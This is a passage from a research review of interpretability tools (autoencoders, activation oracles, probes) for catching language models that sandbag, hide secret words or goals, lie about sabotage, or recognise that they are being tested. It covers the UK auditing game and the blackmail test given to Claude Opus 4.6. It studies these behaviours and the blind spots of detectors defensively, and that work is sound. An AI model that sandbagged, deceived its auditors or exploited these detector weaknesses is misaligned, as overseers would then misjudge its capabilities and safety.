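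They also looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. A claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim from a description also tended to harm the reconstructed activation more than removing a false one, but the effect varied too much to settle whether any single claim was true. All these results concern claims about the input, which an auditor can check by reading it, and may not carry over to claims about what the model is thinking. Relying on repetition could even favour claims about the input, because a theme that runs through a passage will show up at many tokens, while a brief thought may show up at only one.

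Lek and colleagues measured confabulation in the four autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the autoencoders' claims had no support in the source text or contradicted it. These figures probably overstate the problem for an auditor, because withheld knowledge is by definition missing from the text. For example, a correct claim that the model is hiding the word "gold" would count as unsupported. But many of the errors, like the names for Jonn Hart, are plainly wrong.

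The descriptions were useful despite these errors. A judge that saw only a description answered multiple-choice questions about the source text correctly 79–86% of the time. Lek and colleagues also compared each description with the description of a very similar text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". This is a strict form of the shuffled-activation control, since a description that only mentions lending a book would fit both texts. When they trained their own autoencoders, the descriptions became better at separating such pairs but also contained more unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

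Training can have this effect because it rewards reconstruction rather than accuracy. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to compare rival descriptions of the same activation. The verbalizer's description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than a copy with one claim made false in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which is not clearly better than chance. However, Denamganaï treated the original description as true, and any false claims already in it would make the two versions harder to tell apart.

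A reconstruction score also needs a baseline. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how closely reconstructions match the wrong activations and treats that as the chance level. Without this baseline, a score could look good just because a model's activations have a lot in common.

Editing the model's activations tests a particular claim about them more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The autoencoder's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

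This result might only show that putting "mouse" in a description makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The edit mentioned no particular number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

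*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that only an intervention of this kind tests whether an activation does what a description says it does. But each intervention tests only the claim that the researcher edits, and a description may contain a dozen others. Readouts have also not yet helped much to predict behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent various interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders, and asked it to predict how a model would respond to an edited prompt. None of the tools improved its predictions.

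### Learning the wrong property

A linear probe can learn to detect something other than what its label describes. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each trained to hide one of five words. A probe on the copies' activations identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even on unrelated prompts. But the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same 20 copies, so it could have learned to recognise each copy by other traces of its training and then given the word that went with it.

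Using the original model as a control wouldn't reveal this, because all the fine-tuned copies differ from it. A better test would be to train the probe on some of the copies that hide "leaf" and check whether it detects the word in a copy left out of training. Researchers can also refit the probe with the labels randomly reassigned. If it still scores well on its training examples, a high score on those examples with the real labels means little.

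Text-writing readouts can have this problem too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested. Descriptions mentioning this suspicion were more common on test transcripts than in ordinary use, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic. A readout that responds to how artificial a prompt looks could produce both results, even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so it had probably picked up the topic.

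### Which confidence scores mean anything?

An auditor could tolerate many wrong answers if the readout showed which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence in the secret-word game, with 6,000 trials per method for each of four oracles. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means the score is no better than chance at telling them apart.

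| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 92–96% |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 72–89% |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 67–91% |
| Probability of the label "very high" when asked about confidence | 22–43% | 64–81% |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 40–53% |

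The confidence that an oracle states does not indicate whether its answer is right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100 almost every time. In one pair of trials with a model hiding "blue", the Qwen3.6-27B oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but the agreement among sampled answers was 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one.

A confidence score can rank answers well without being calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Agreement among samples can be calibrated fairly well by adjusting the randomness of the sampling, and five known secret words are enough to do this. Bauer and colleagues instead used agreement as a filter. Their oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten samples agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases.

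Scoring a list of candidates works best, and it shows that oracles often contain more information than appears in their written answers. Nearly all the wrong written answers were generic words, such as "secret" or "password", or no answer. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word still scored highest among the 20 candidates. But this method always picks something from the list, even if the true answer isn't on it, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal may have no list.

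None of these scores shows where an answer came from. An oracle that guesses from its own knowledge may make the same guess 20 times. The oracle that kept returning 10 for arithmetic problems could have scored well on agreement and still been wrong.

### Oracles that learn not to report a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* finds that training an oracle on the model under suspicion can make it worse at recovering what that model hides. The researchers trained separate oracles on activations from the original Qwen3-8B and from copies that hid different words, using the same questions and texts each time. When tested on copies trained only on the secret-word game, the oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy with a different secret were right 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy with the same secret were right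 35% of the time.

A probe on these oracles' own activations could identify the word well above chance, so the information reached them, but they failed to turn it into an answer. When the researchers removed the effect of oracle training from layers 18 to 23, the right word became more likely again. A plausible reason is that traces of the word were present throughout training but never helped the oracle answer a question, so it learned to ignore them. The effect was smaller with copies trained to refuse more strictly, which were harder for all the oracles to read. The study covers one small model and five words, so it is unclear how common this failure is.

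An oracle's failure to find a secret is weak evidence that the model has none. An auditor can check whether the oracle misses a certain kind of secret by testing it on a model known to hide that kind. If the original model is available, an oracle trained on it is safer than one trained on the suspect copy.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers train 20 copies of a model to hide one word each, and only one copy hides "gold". They send the message "Give me a hint" to every copy and to the original model, and take activations from that message before the model writes anything. As a shuffled control, they pair the answer "gold" with activations from the 19 copies that hide other words. The table gives invented figures for how often the readout returns "gold".

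| Copy hiding "gold" | Original model | Copies hiding other words | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 1% | The activations contain information about this copy's word |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | The answer comes from the message or from the reader's own habits |
| 40% | 1% | 40% | The readout detects that the model plays the game, then guesses a typical secret word |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | The word is absent from these activations, or the readout can't report it |

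Comparing only with the original model wouldn't catch a readout that recognises the game and guesses "gold". The text also has to be identical in all three conditions, because if the copy has already written that its word is a metal used for rings, anyone could guess "gold" from that hint.

In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a real test much like this one. They took four open models and made three copies of each, every copy with a different hidden word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They then used autoencoders trained only on the original models to describe the copies' activations. Where the copies of a model were given the same text, the descriptions contained the copy's own word at 12–25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text and the reader were the same for each set of three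 copies, so the difference must have come from the activations. This is strong evidence that a readout can recover information that came from neither the prompt nor the reader.

The result is weaker evidence that the copies were thinking of their words at the time, because narrow training can leave traces of a word in activations even on unrelated prompts. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that an oracle could detect a pirate-themed vector added to a model's activations before the change was visible in the text. Training a model to keep a secret may similarly add a constant signal that is easier to read than ordinary knowledge. To test whether a copy uses the word, researchers could change "gold" to "silver" in the description, add the resulting difference to the activations, and see whether the copy starts giving hints about silver.

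## Can a readout show that a model is sandbagging?

If a model sandbags on a dangerous-capability test, its developer may wrongly conclude that it can't help with a cyberattack, for example, and release it with weaker protections than it needs. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the UK AI Security Institute says it studies sandbagging because of the risk of wrong safety assessments and policy decisions.

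A model could also hold back on work that matters for safety, such as reviewing code for security flaws. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, because the overseer usually has no answer key and may not notice that anything is missing. Most detection research concerns tests with known answers, where the overseer can see that the score is low but not why.

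### Password-locked models as stand-ins

To confirm that a model is sandbagging, researchers need to know what it can really do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues dealt with this in 2024 by introducing password-locked models, whose true ability researchers can measure by supplying the password. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, one such model gives the correct answer, 11, with the password and answers 8 without it.

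An earlier post, *Password-locked models*, argues that these models are a fair test for evaluators because deceptive models may be able to underperform in similar circumstances. If a safety plan depends on a model being too weak for some task, the evaluation should at least be able to uncover an ability locked behind a password.

A password-locked model resembles a strategically sandbagging model mostly in its outward behavior. A model that underperformed strategically would work out that a low score serves some goal, choose which questions to fail, and perhaps change its approach if an evaluator became suspicious. A password-locked model has learned from its training when to do badly and doesn't need to reason about it. Taylor and colleagues place their locked models somewhere between harmless models that haven't shown their full ability and models that scheme coherently.

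An activation probe for deception may find less in a locked model than in one that deceives deliberately, because the locked model may not represent itself as underperforming.

### The UK auditing game

In an auditing game published by Taylor and colleagues in December 2025, one team prepared five models and another tried to identify the sandbaggers. Two models were password-locked sandbaggers and three were harmless. The tests covered reasoning, coding, science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one test with its password than without it, while the harmless models had to score within 5 points of their original versions.

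The auditors had the models' weights and could compare each model with a smaller one that they knew to be harmless. They could not compare the five models with each other or with their original versions, because a real evaluator may have only one model to examine. To win, they had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to all three harmless models. They also had to support each accusation with understandable evidence.

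In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use deception probes. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 example answers from a stronger model. The table gives their estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
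| Oak | Sandbagged on the hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, they were confident that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model fit to deploy. The one model they classified correctly in that phase was Oak, and this was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging only on the hacking test, where it scored 75%, but the auditors were more suspicious of its 92% on the reasoning test.

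The auditors' mistakes about harmless models show how easily suspicion can make ordinary results look like evidence of sandbagging. Yew was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but the auditors expected it to be more capable and became suspicious when it wasn't. An AI tool that read Baobab's transcripts treated a score of 49.9% on the science questions as a possible sign of deliberate calibration because it was so close to half.

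Five models are too few to estimate an error rate. Flipping a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19% of the time. The auditors' estimates are probably also more extreme than their real beliefs, because the rules required an estimate of at least 90% for a successful accusation. The other team had also chosen the models and tests to be difficult. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the auditors caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the three harmless models.

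### What the deception probes picked up

The auditors trained their probes on simple true and false statements, each preceded by an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character. They then checked whether activations from the capability tests looked more like the dishonest examples.

Cedar's probe scores were higher than the comparison model's on many tests, at both a middle layer and the last layer, and no other model showed such a consistent increase. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's scores fell when they supplied the password. The difference remained after they accounted for whether Cedar had answered correctly, so the probes were not simply detecting wrong answers. This is good evidence that even a password lock added by training can produce activations that resemble deception. However, in tic-tac-toe the probes tended to indicate more deception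 when Cedar played well than when it blundered, which doesn't fit this pattern.

The probes did not work on Oak. The auditors checked the probes by telling a model to sandbag and seeing whether its probe score rose. Oak's score didn't rise, so they disregarded its probes. A failed check leaves an auditor with no evidence either way, but that is better than relying on a misleading score.

False alarms had several causes. Baobab and Oak both overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, which set off the probes. The auditors could see which words were responsible but had no reliable way to subtract their effect. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger and more varied set.

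Comparison text is hard to choose even with plenty of data. It should resemble the test, or the probe may respond to the change of subject rather than to sandbagging. But the auditor must also be certain that the model is not sandbagging on the comparison text, which is harder the more closely that text resembles the test.

The auditors would have done somewhat better in the first phase if they had relied more on the probes. They had little reason to at the time, because the probes gave them only a number and they could not tell what it measured. Transcripts seemed easier to interpret but misled them more often.

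After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried probes trained specifically on sandbagging. These scored higher on Cedar than on the comparison model for hacking and tic-tac-toe, but not for reasoning, where Cedar was also sandbagging. The probes also failed to detect Oak. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found some suspicious features, including one for the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, which was more active when Cedar was sandbagging than when it had the password. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. An auditor could easily have mistaken that for a sign of sandbagging.

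Training gave the clearest evidence. Both sandbaggers recovered their full performance on a test after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of it. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test, but Taylor and colleagues did it afterwards. Harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it. A large gain shows that a model could do better, but not that it was sandbagging.

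### Probes for sabotage and lies

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained much larger probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false. Usually the transcript itself shows that the statement is false, for instance because a tool has just returned a different result. This makes labelling easy, but cases are harder when only the model's own knowledge shows whether a statement is a lie.

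Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once. To apply it to an agent's actions, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and fill in the reply. They run the probe once with "No" and once with "Yes", and use the difference:

$$\text{score} = f(\text{No}) - f(\text{Yes})$$

If the probe gives 0.8 after "No" and 0.3 after "Yes", the score is 0.5, which suggests that "No" is the lie. If it gives 0.8 after both, the score is zero. In principle, subtracting should help with the problem in the auditing game, because a habit such as using double negatives wouldn't change the score if it raised both numbers equally.

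In 14 scenarios from the SHADE-Arena collection, agents carried out an ordinary task, and some also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. The best probe ranked a step of sabotage above an innocent step 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. In a second collection, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probe is only slightly more accurate, but it takes far less compute to run than a language model reading the same transcript.

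The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the text monitors didn't have access to the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the activations could contain traces of the instruction to sabotage. But this advantage can't explain the whole result. The agent already had its instructions before it began the sabotage, and steps from that period counted as innocent, so a probe that detected only the instructions would have flagged those steps too.

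In a test that comes closer to detecting withheld knowledge, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal in identical words, but only one was lying. The probe ranked the lie above the honest denial 99.5% of the time. With a threshold set beforehand, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. A constant difference between the two models might explain some of this separation, but probes could also distinguish transcripts about a model's true hidden goal from those about other goals, with a score of up to 99.7%.

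Hollinsworth and colleagues studied lies and sabotage, not low test scores. Their method should carry over to a model that works out the answer 11 and then writes 8, because the model believes the written answer is false. An agent that fails a hacking challenge by giving up early hasn't stated anything false. An auditor could ask it afterwards whether it did its best and probe the answer "Yes", but this works only if the model represents itself as having held back, which a password-locked model might not do.

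### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Whereas a deception probe tests for one property, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for any unusual processing, without needing to know what kind to expect. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The public model learns to imitate the suspect model's everyday processing, but not behaviour that those prompts never trigger.

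They then give both models new prompts and add up the distances between their activations over all layers:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

Researchers judge whether a distance is unusually large by comparing it with distances on ordinary prompts. If these average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a group of prompts that averages 1.4 is $(1.4-0.3)/0.1 = 11$ standard deviations above the ordinary average.

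One of the models Haselhorst and colleagues tested was a version of Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless it receives a password. They used 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many everyday subjects. The group in multiple-choice format was about 11 standard deviations above normal, or nearly 13 with a measure that compares only the directions of activations, not their size. Prompts containing the password stood out even more, but an auditor wouldn't know the password. An auditor can easily include multiple-choice questions in any audit, and the method doesn't need the model to write any answers.

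A large distance shows that the suspect processes multiple-choice questions unusually, but sandbagging is only one possible reason. Training a model on such questions to improve its scores could also separate it from the clean model. Every suspect was tested on the same 518 groups, so multiple-choice prompts are unlikely to always cause large distances, but none of the suspects had harmless extra training on exams. Testing a model that did would show whether the method can distinguish such training from sandbagging.

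The method was also tested only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and each new model to be checked needs its own training run. Results were weaker for behaviour that developers had introduced in normal training. On politically sensitive questions about China, results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 were 4 to 5 standard deviations above normal, but those for DeepSeek's model were only 1 to 2 above. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

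### Telling sandbagging from instructions and fine-tuning

Researchers can make a model sandbag by telling it to underperform or by fine-tuning it to do so. Readouts tend to work better on models that were told to. In *White Box Control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor report very encouraging early results with such models. Their probes generally, though not always, did worse on fine-tuned sandbaggers.

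When a model has been instructed to sandbag, a readout may succeed through text inversion, by recovering an instruction that an auditor could have read in the prompt. A model that sandbags without being told to would have no such instruction, so a high score on instructed models is weak evidence of how well the readout would work on that kind of model.

The same problem can arise when a model writes out its intention. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Boxo and colleagues (2025), who found that a sandbagging probe's score fell from 0.94 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, on model organisms that never stated their intent in text. The probe may have relied on the written intention, or those models may not have represented an intention at all. Either way, the higher score doesn't show how well the probe detects silent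 sandbagging, and a monitor that reads the text would have caught the cases on which the probe did best.

If a model was fine-tuned to sandbag, a probe may detect the fine-tuning rather than the sandbagging. Soopal and colleagues found that probes trained to distinguish a sandbagger from its base model also flagged 99% of the examples from harmless fine-tuned models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, where they found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations strongly enough for simple tools to reveal the subject.

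Activation oracles seem to have the same difficulty. Agarwal and Agarwal (2026) got only a weak signal from a fine-tuned sandbagger. They had no honest model with matching training for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether the signal came from the sandbagging or the fine-tuning. Oracles can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to training traces. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included sandbagging on safety-related questions in their tests of oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, and found that simple rewordings of a question could raise or lower the scores by 10%. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently explained the model's answer with an invented story about memorable brand names.

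Detectors that read text can fail in a similar way. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* describes one that caught 89% of sandbagging when the honest and sandbagged examples came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model was writing. A method that checked whether a model behaved consistently across contexts caught 67% of cases with a 5% false-alarm rate.

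The best control for all these problems is a model that has had similar training but hasn't learned to sandbag. Researchers can make one for an experiment. An outside evaluator who receives a single finished model usually can't, and has to rely on weaker checks, such as testing whether the probe also responds to unrelated fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

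A model that underperforms only on tests must somehow distinguish them from ordinary use. If it recognises a test without mentioning this, an evaluator has reason to trust its score less. This is at most indirect evidence of sandbagging, because a model can recognise a test and still perform at its full ability.

Developers mostly check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, which can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests as tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility without being asked only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have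 concluded that Opus 4.6 was less aware of being tested.

In their audit of Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to look for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to retire it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the example they present, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

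To measure this more systematically, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and had another model check each description for signs that Claude thought it was in a test. They counted a transcript as aware if the checker flagged at least one of its 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the checker 97% of the time.

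By this measure, Claude showed awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, its written output never mentioned being tested. On some capability benchmarks, the descriptions named the benchmark.

The 5% threshold is there because the method also flagged 4% of ordinary coding transcripts. That rate was measured on only 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%, and evaluations only slightly above 5% are weak evidence. Small errors also add up because the method checks 50 tokens per transcript. If one description in a thousand mentioned testing for no good reason, independently of the others, the method would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

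There is no way to look up what Claude really believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. Two checks compared different prompts, so the readout might only have responded to how artificial the prompts looked. The third check kept the prompts the same and changed the activations. They took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt, then added or subtracted it as Claude responded. Across six evaluations, the measured awareness rose when they added the difference and fell when they subtracted it.

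This result makes it harder to attribute the descriptions to how the prompt looks. It is also partly circular, because the researchers added a "testing" signal to the activations and the autoencoder's descriptions then mentioned testing. The check shows that the readout can detect the signal, but not that the signal amounts to a belief when it arises naturally, or that Claude acts on it.

The measure also missed some of the awareness that Claude expressed in writing on the blackmail test, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a reply several thousand tokens long. But even when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at tokens right next to the words in which Claude mentioned a test, the descriptions showed no sign of awareness. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that Claude thinks it is in a test 20% of the time.

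They considered asking Claude afterwards whether it had been in a test. But a model might answer dishonestly. It might also realize it had been in a test only when asked, so the institute's 45.5% could overstate how often Opus 4.6 had noticed at the time.

To address the lack of ground truth about when a model recognises a test, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it does, and to mention neither tests nor the symbol in its reasoning. How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on the system prompt. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and 94% when the model was told that this was an evaluation. When the model was told that it wasn't one, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every dataset tried.

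They then tested whether ten linear probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian lens could predict the symbol from activations before it appeared. The Jacobian lens is a relative of the logit lens that replaces the remaining layers with an estimate of their average effect. The table gives the median score over four benchmarks for the best version of each readout, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

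| Readout | Chance of ranking an answer with the symbol above one without it |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 0.72 |
| Linear probe | 0.66 |
| Activation oracle | 0.63 |

Even these figures are biased upward, because they come from the best of many versions. On one of the four benchmarks, none of the three did clearly better than chance. The Jacobian lens was more useful on real user conversations, where it scored 0.82, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance where it would work.

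The symbol is an imperfect label because it may indicate an exam-like format more than a general belief about being tested. It appeared in almost every answer to standard exam questions but rarely on safety tests, where the original Qwen often commented on the intent behind a request. Donnelly and colleagues also built the readouts on the original model and applied them to the retrained one, which could have weakened the readouts. The study didn't test natural language autoencoders, so it doesn't contradict the Opus 4.6 results, but it does show that a readout can look sensible and still fail when checked against labels for individual answers.

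### How likely is a flagged model to be sandbagging?

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the models it flags if few models sandbag. Suppose that 5% of models do, and that a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are sandbagging and the detector flags 45 of those. It also flags 95 of the 950 honest ones. The share of flagged models that are really sandbagging is

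$$P(\text{sandbagging} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{45}{45+95} \approx 32\%$$

About two-thirds of the models the detector flags would not be sandbagging. A negative result is more informative in this example, because only five of the 860 models the detector clears are sandbagging (0.6%). The next table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions. Its last row uses the rates for the consistency check in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, as if they applied to whole models.

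| Models that sandbag | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models flagged | Flagged models that are sandbagging | Cleared models that are sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 67% | 5% | 41% | 1.8% |

Nobody knows what share of models sandbag. Bloom and Taylor found no overt signs of sandbagging in the test runs they had recently examined, which suggests that obvious cases are rare but is little evidence about subtle ones. Detection rates are just as uncertain, because they come from models that researchers built for the purpose. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate a detection rate from their ten models and single team of auditors.

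When sandbagging is rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few sandbaggers. An auditor can reduce them by running a second test on the flagged models. If the second test has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag an average of 40.5 of the 45 sandbaggers and 9.5 of the 95 honest models, and 81% of the models flagged by both tests will be sandbagging. Two deception probes wouldn't achieve this if double negatives cause false alarms in both. Combining a probe with a different kind of evidence, such as a large gain after training on one correct demonstration, is more likely to work.

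The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads only to a short training run to check for hidden ability, 95 unnecessary runs may be acceptable to find 45 sandbaggers. If it delays a release or leads to a public accusation, an evaluator would need much stronger evidence than any current readout provides by itself.

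## Can the hidden ability itself be recovered?

Detecting that a model is sandbagging doesn't show how well it can do the task. To measure that, an evaluator has to get the model to do the task properly, and reading its activations is often not enough.

### Facts and abilities

As with refused answers, a readout is most likely to recover a short fact, such as a name or the right letter in a multiple-choice question, because a model can work it out before writing anything.

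An ability is different because the model does most of the work while it writes. Suppose a model could write a working 200-line program but sandbags and writes a broken one. Its activations come from writing the broken program. They may also contain the correct line wherever it inserts a bug on purpose, but the other lines of the working program don't exist anywhere in the model, because it never worked them out. To recover the ability, an evaluator usually has to get the model to do the work, by editing its activations during the run, changing its weights or finding a better prompt.

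*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting an ability from possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of tasks. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. Under this definition, proving that a model lacks an ability is hard, because nobody may have tried the right prompt.

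Methods for recovering a hidden ability differ a good deal in what the evaluator needs to have already:

| Method | Access to the model | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Editing activations at one layer | Reading and changing activations | Runs of the same model answering honestly and sandbagging; some correct answers for choosing the layer |
| Inserting cached context | Reading and changing the attention cache | The password, or a string like it |
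| Adding noise to the weights | Changing weights | Correct answers for scoring |
| Switching off attention heads | Reading and changing activations | An honest reference state; some correct answers for tuning |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Training | From one to several hundred correct answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Training | A way to grade attempts, and a model that sometimes makes a good one |

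### Editing one layer

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, tested whether a very small edit can undo sandbagging. They made 48 model organisms from versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Three of the 48 simply had an instruction to answer wrongly. The others came in equal numbers from three kinds of training:

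- Fine-tuning taught the model to answer correctly only if the prompt contained a password.
- Reinforcement learning taught it to answer wrongly if the prompt announced an evaluation.
- Circuit breaking started from a password-locked model and pushed the activations in its middle layers away from their usual values whenever the password was missing.

All the tests were multiple-choice science questions, such as what a switch in an electrical circuit can do. For each model, Tan and colleagues ran 40 questions in an honest condition and a sandbagging condition and averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1, is the sandbagging axis $v$ at that layer:

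$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sandbagging}}}{\|\bar{h}_{\text{honest}} - \bar{h}_{\text{sandbagging}}\|}$$

They then ran the model in the sandbagging condition and edited its activations at a single layer. The edit changes only the part of an activation $h$ that lies along the axis, which it sets to the honest average $t$:

$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot v)\,v$$

Suppose each activation has two numbers, the axis is $(1,0)$, and the honest average along it is 5. The edit turns $(1,4)$ into $(5,4)$ and $(2,7)$ into $(5,7)$. It doesn't change the second number, which could contain anything about the question.

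Tan and colleagues measured success as the share of the lost accuracy that the edit restores:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{edited}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{sandbagging}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{honest}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{sandbagging}}}$$

If a model scores 90% when honest, 30% when sandbagging and 87% with the edit, then $R = (87-30)/(90-30) = 57/60 = 0.95$. $R$ is 0 if the edit made no difference and 1 if the model did as well as in the honest condition.

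Excluding the circuit-broken models, a single edit restored at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery across all 33 was 96%. These figures come from questions that were not used to find the axis or choose the layer. On a second set of science questions, with the same axis and layer, 25 of the 33 runs reached the 70% threshold and the median recovery fell to 82%.

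In ten of the runs with models trained by reinforcement learning, the sandbagging model gave the same letter to every question, so its answers were no evidence of what it knew. The edit still passed in nine of the ten. By contrast, the fine-tuned models were right at most 4% of the time when sandbagging, far below chance, so they must have been identifying the right answer in order to avoid it. A readout might have found the answer in those models. It is less clear that a model that always wrote the same letter had an answer to find, but the edit got it to produce one.

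### When the edit works

Tan and colleagues explain the results with a simple account of how these models sandbag. Early layers detect that the password is missing, or that the prompt mentions an evaluation, and write a signal along the axis. A later layer reads the signal together with the question and settles on an answer. An edit should therefore work only within a window of layers:

$$\text{last layer that writes the signal} \;\le\; \text{edited layer} \;\le\; \text{first layer where the answer is settled}$$

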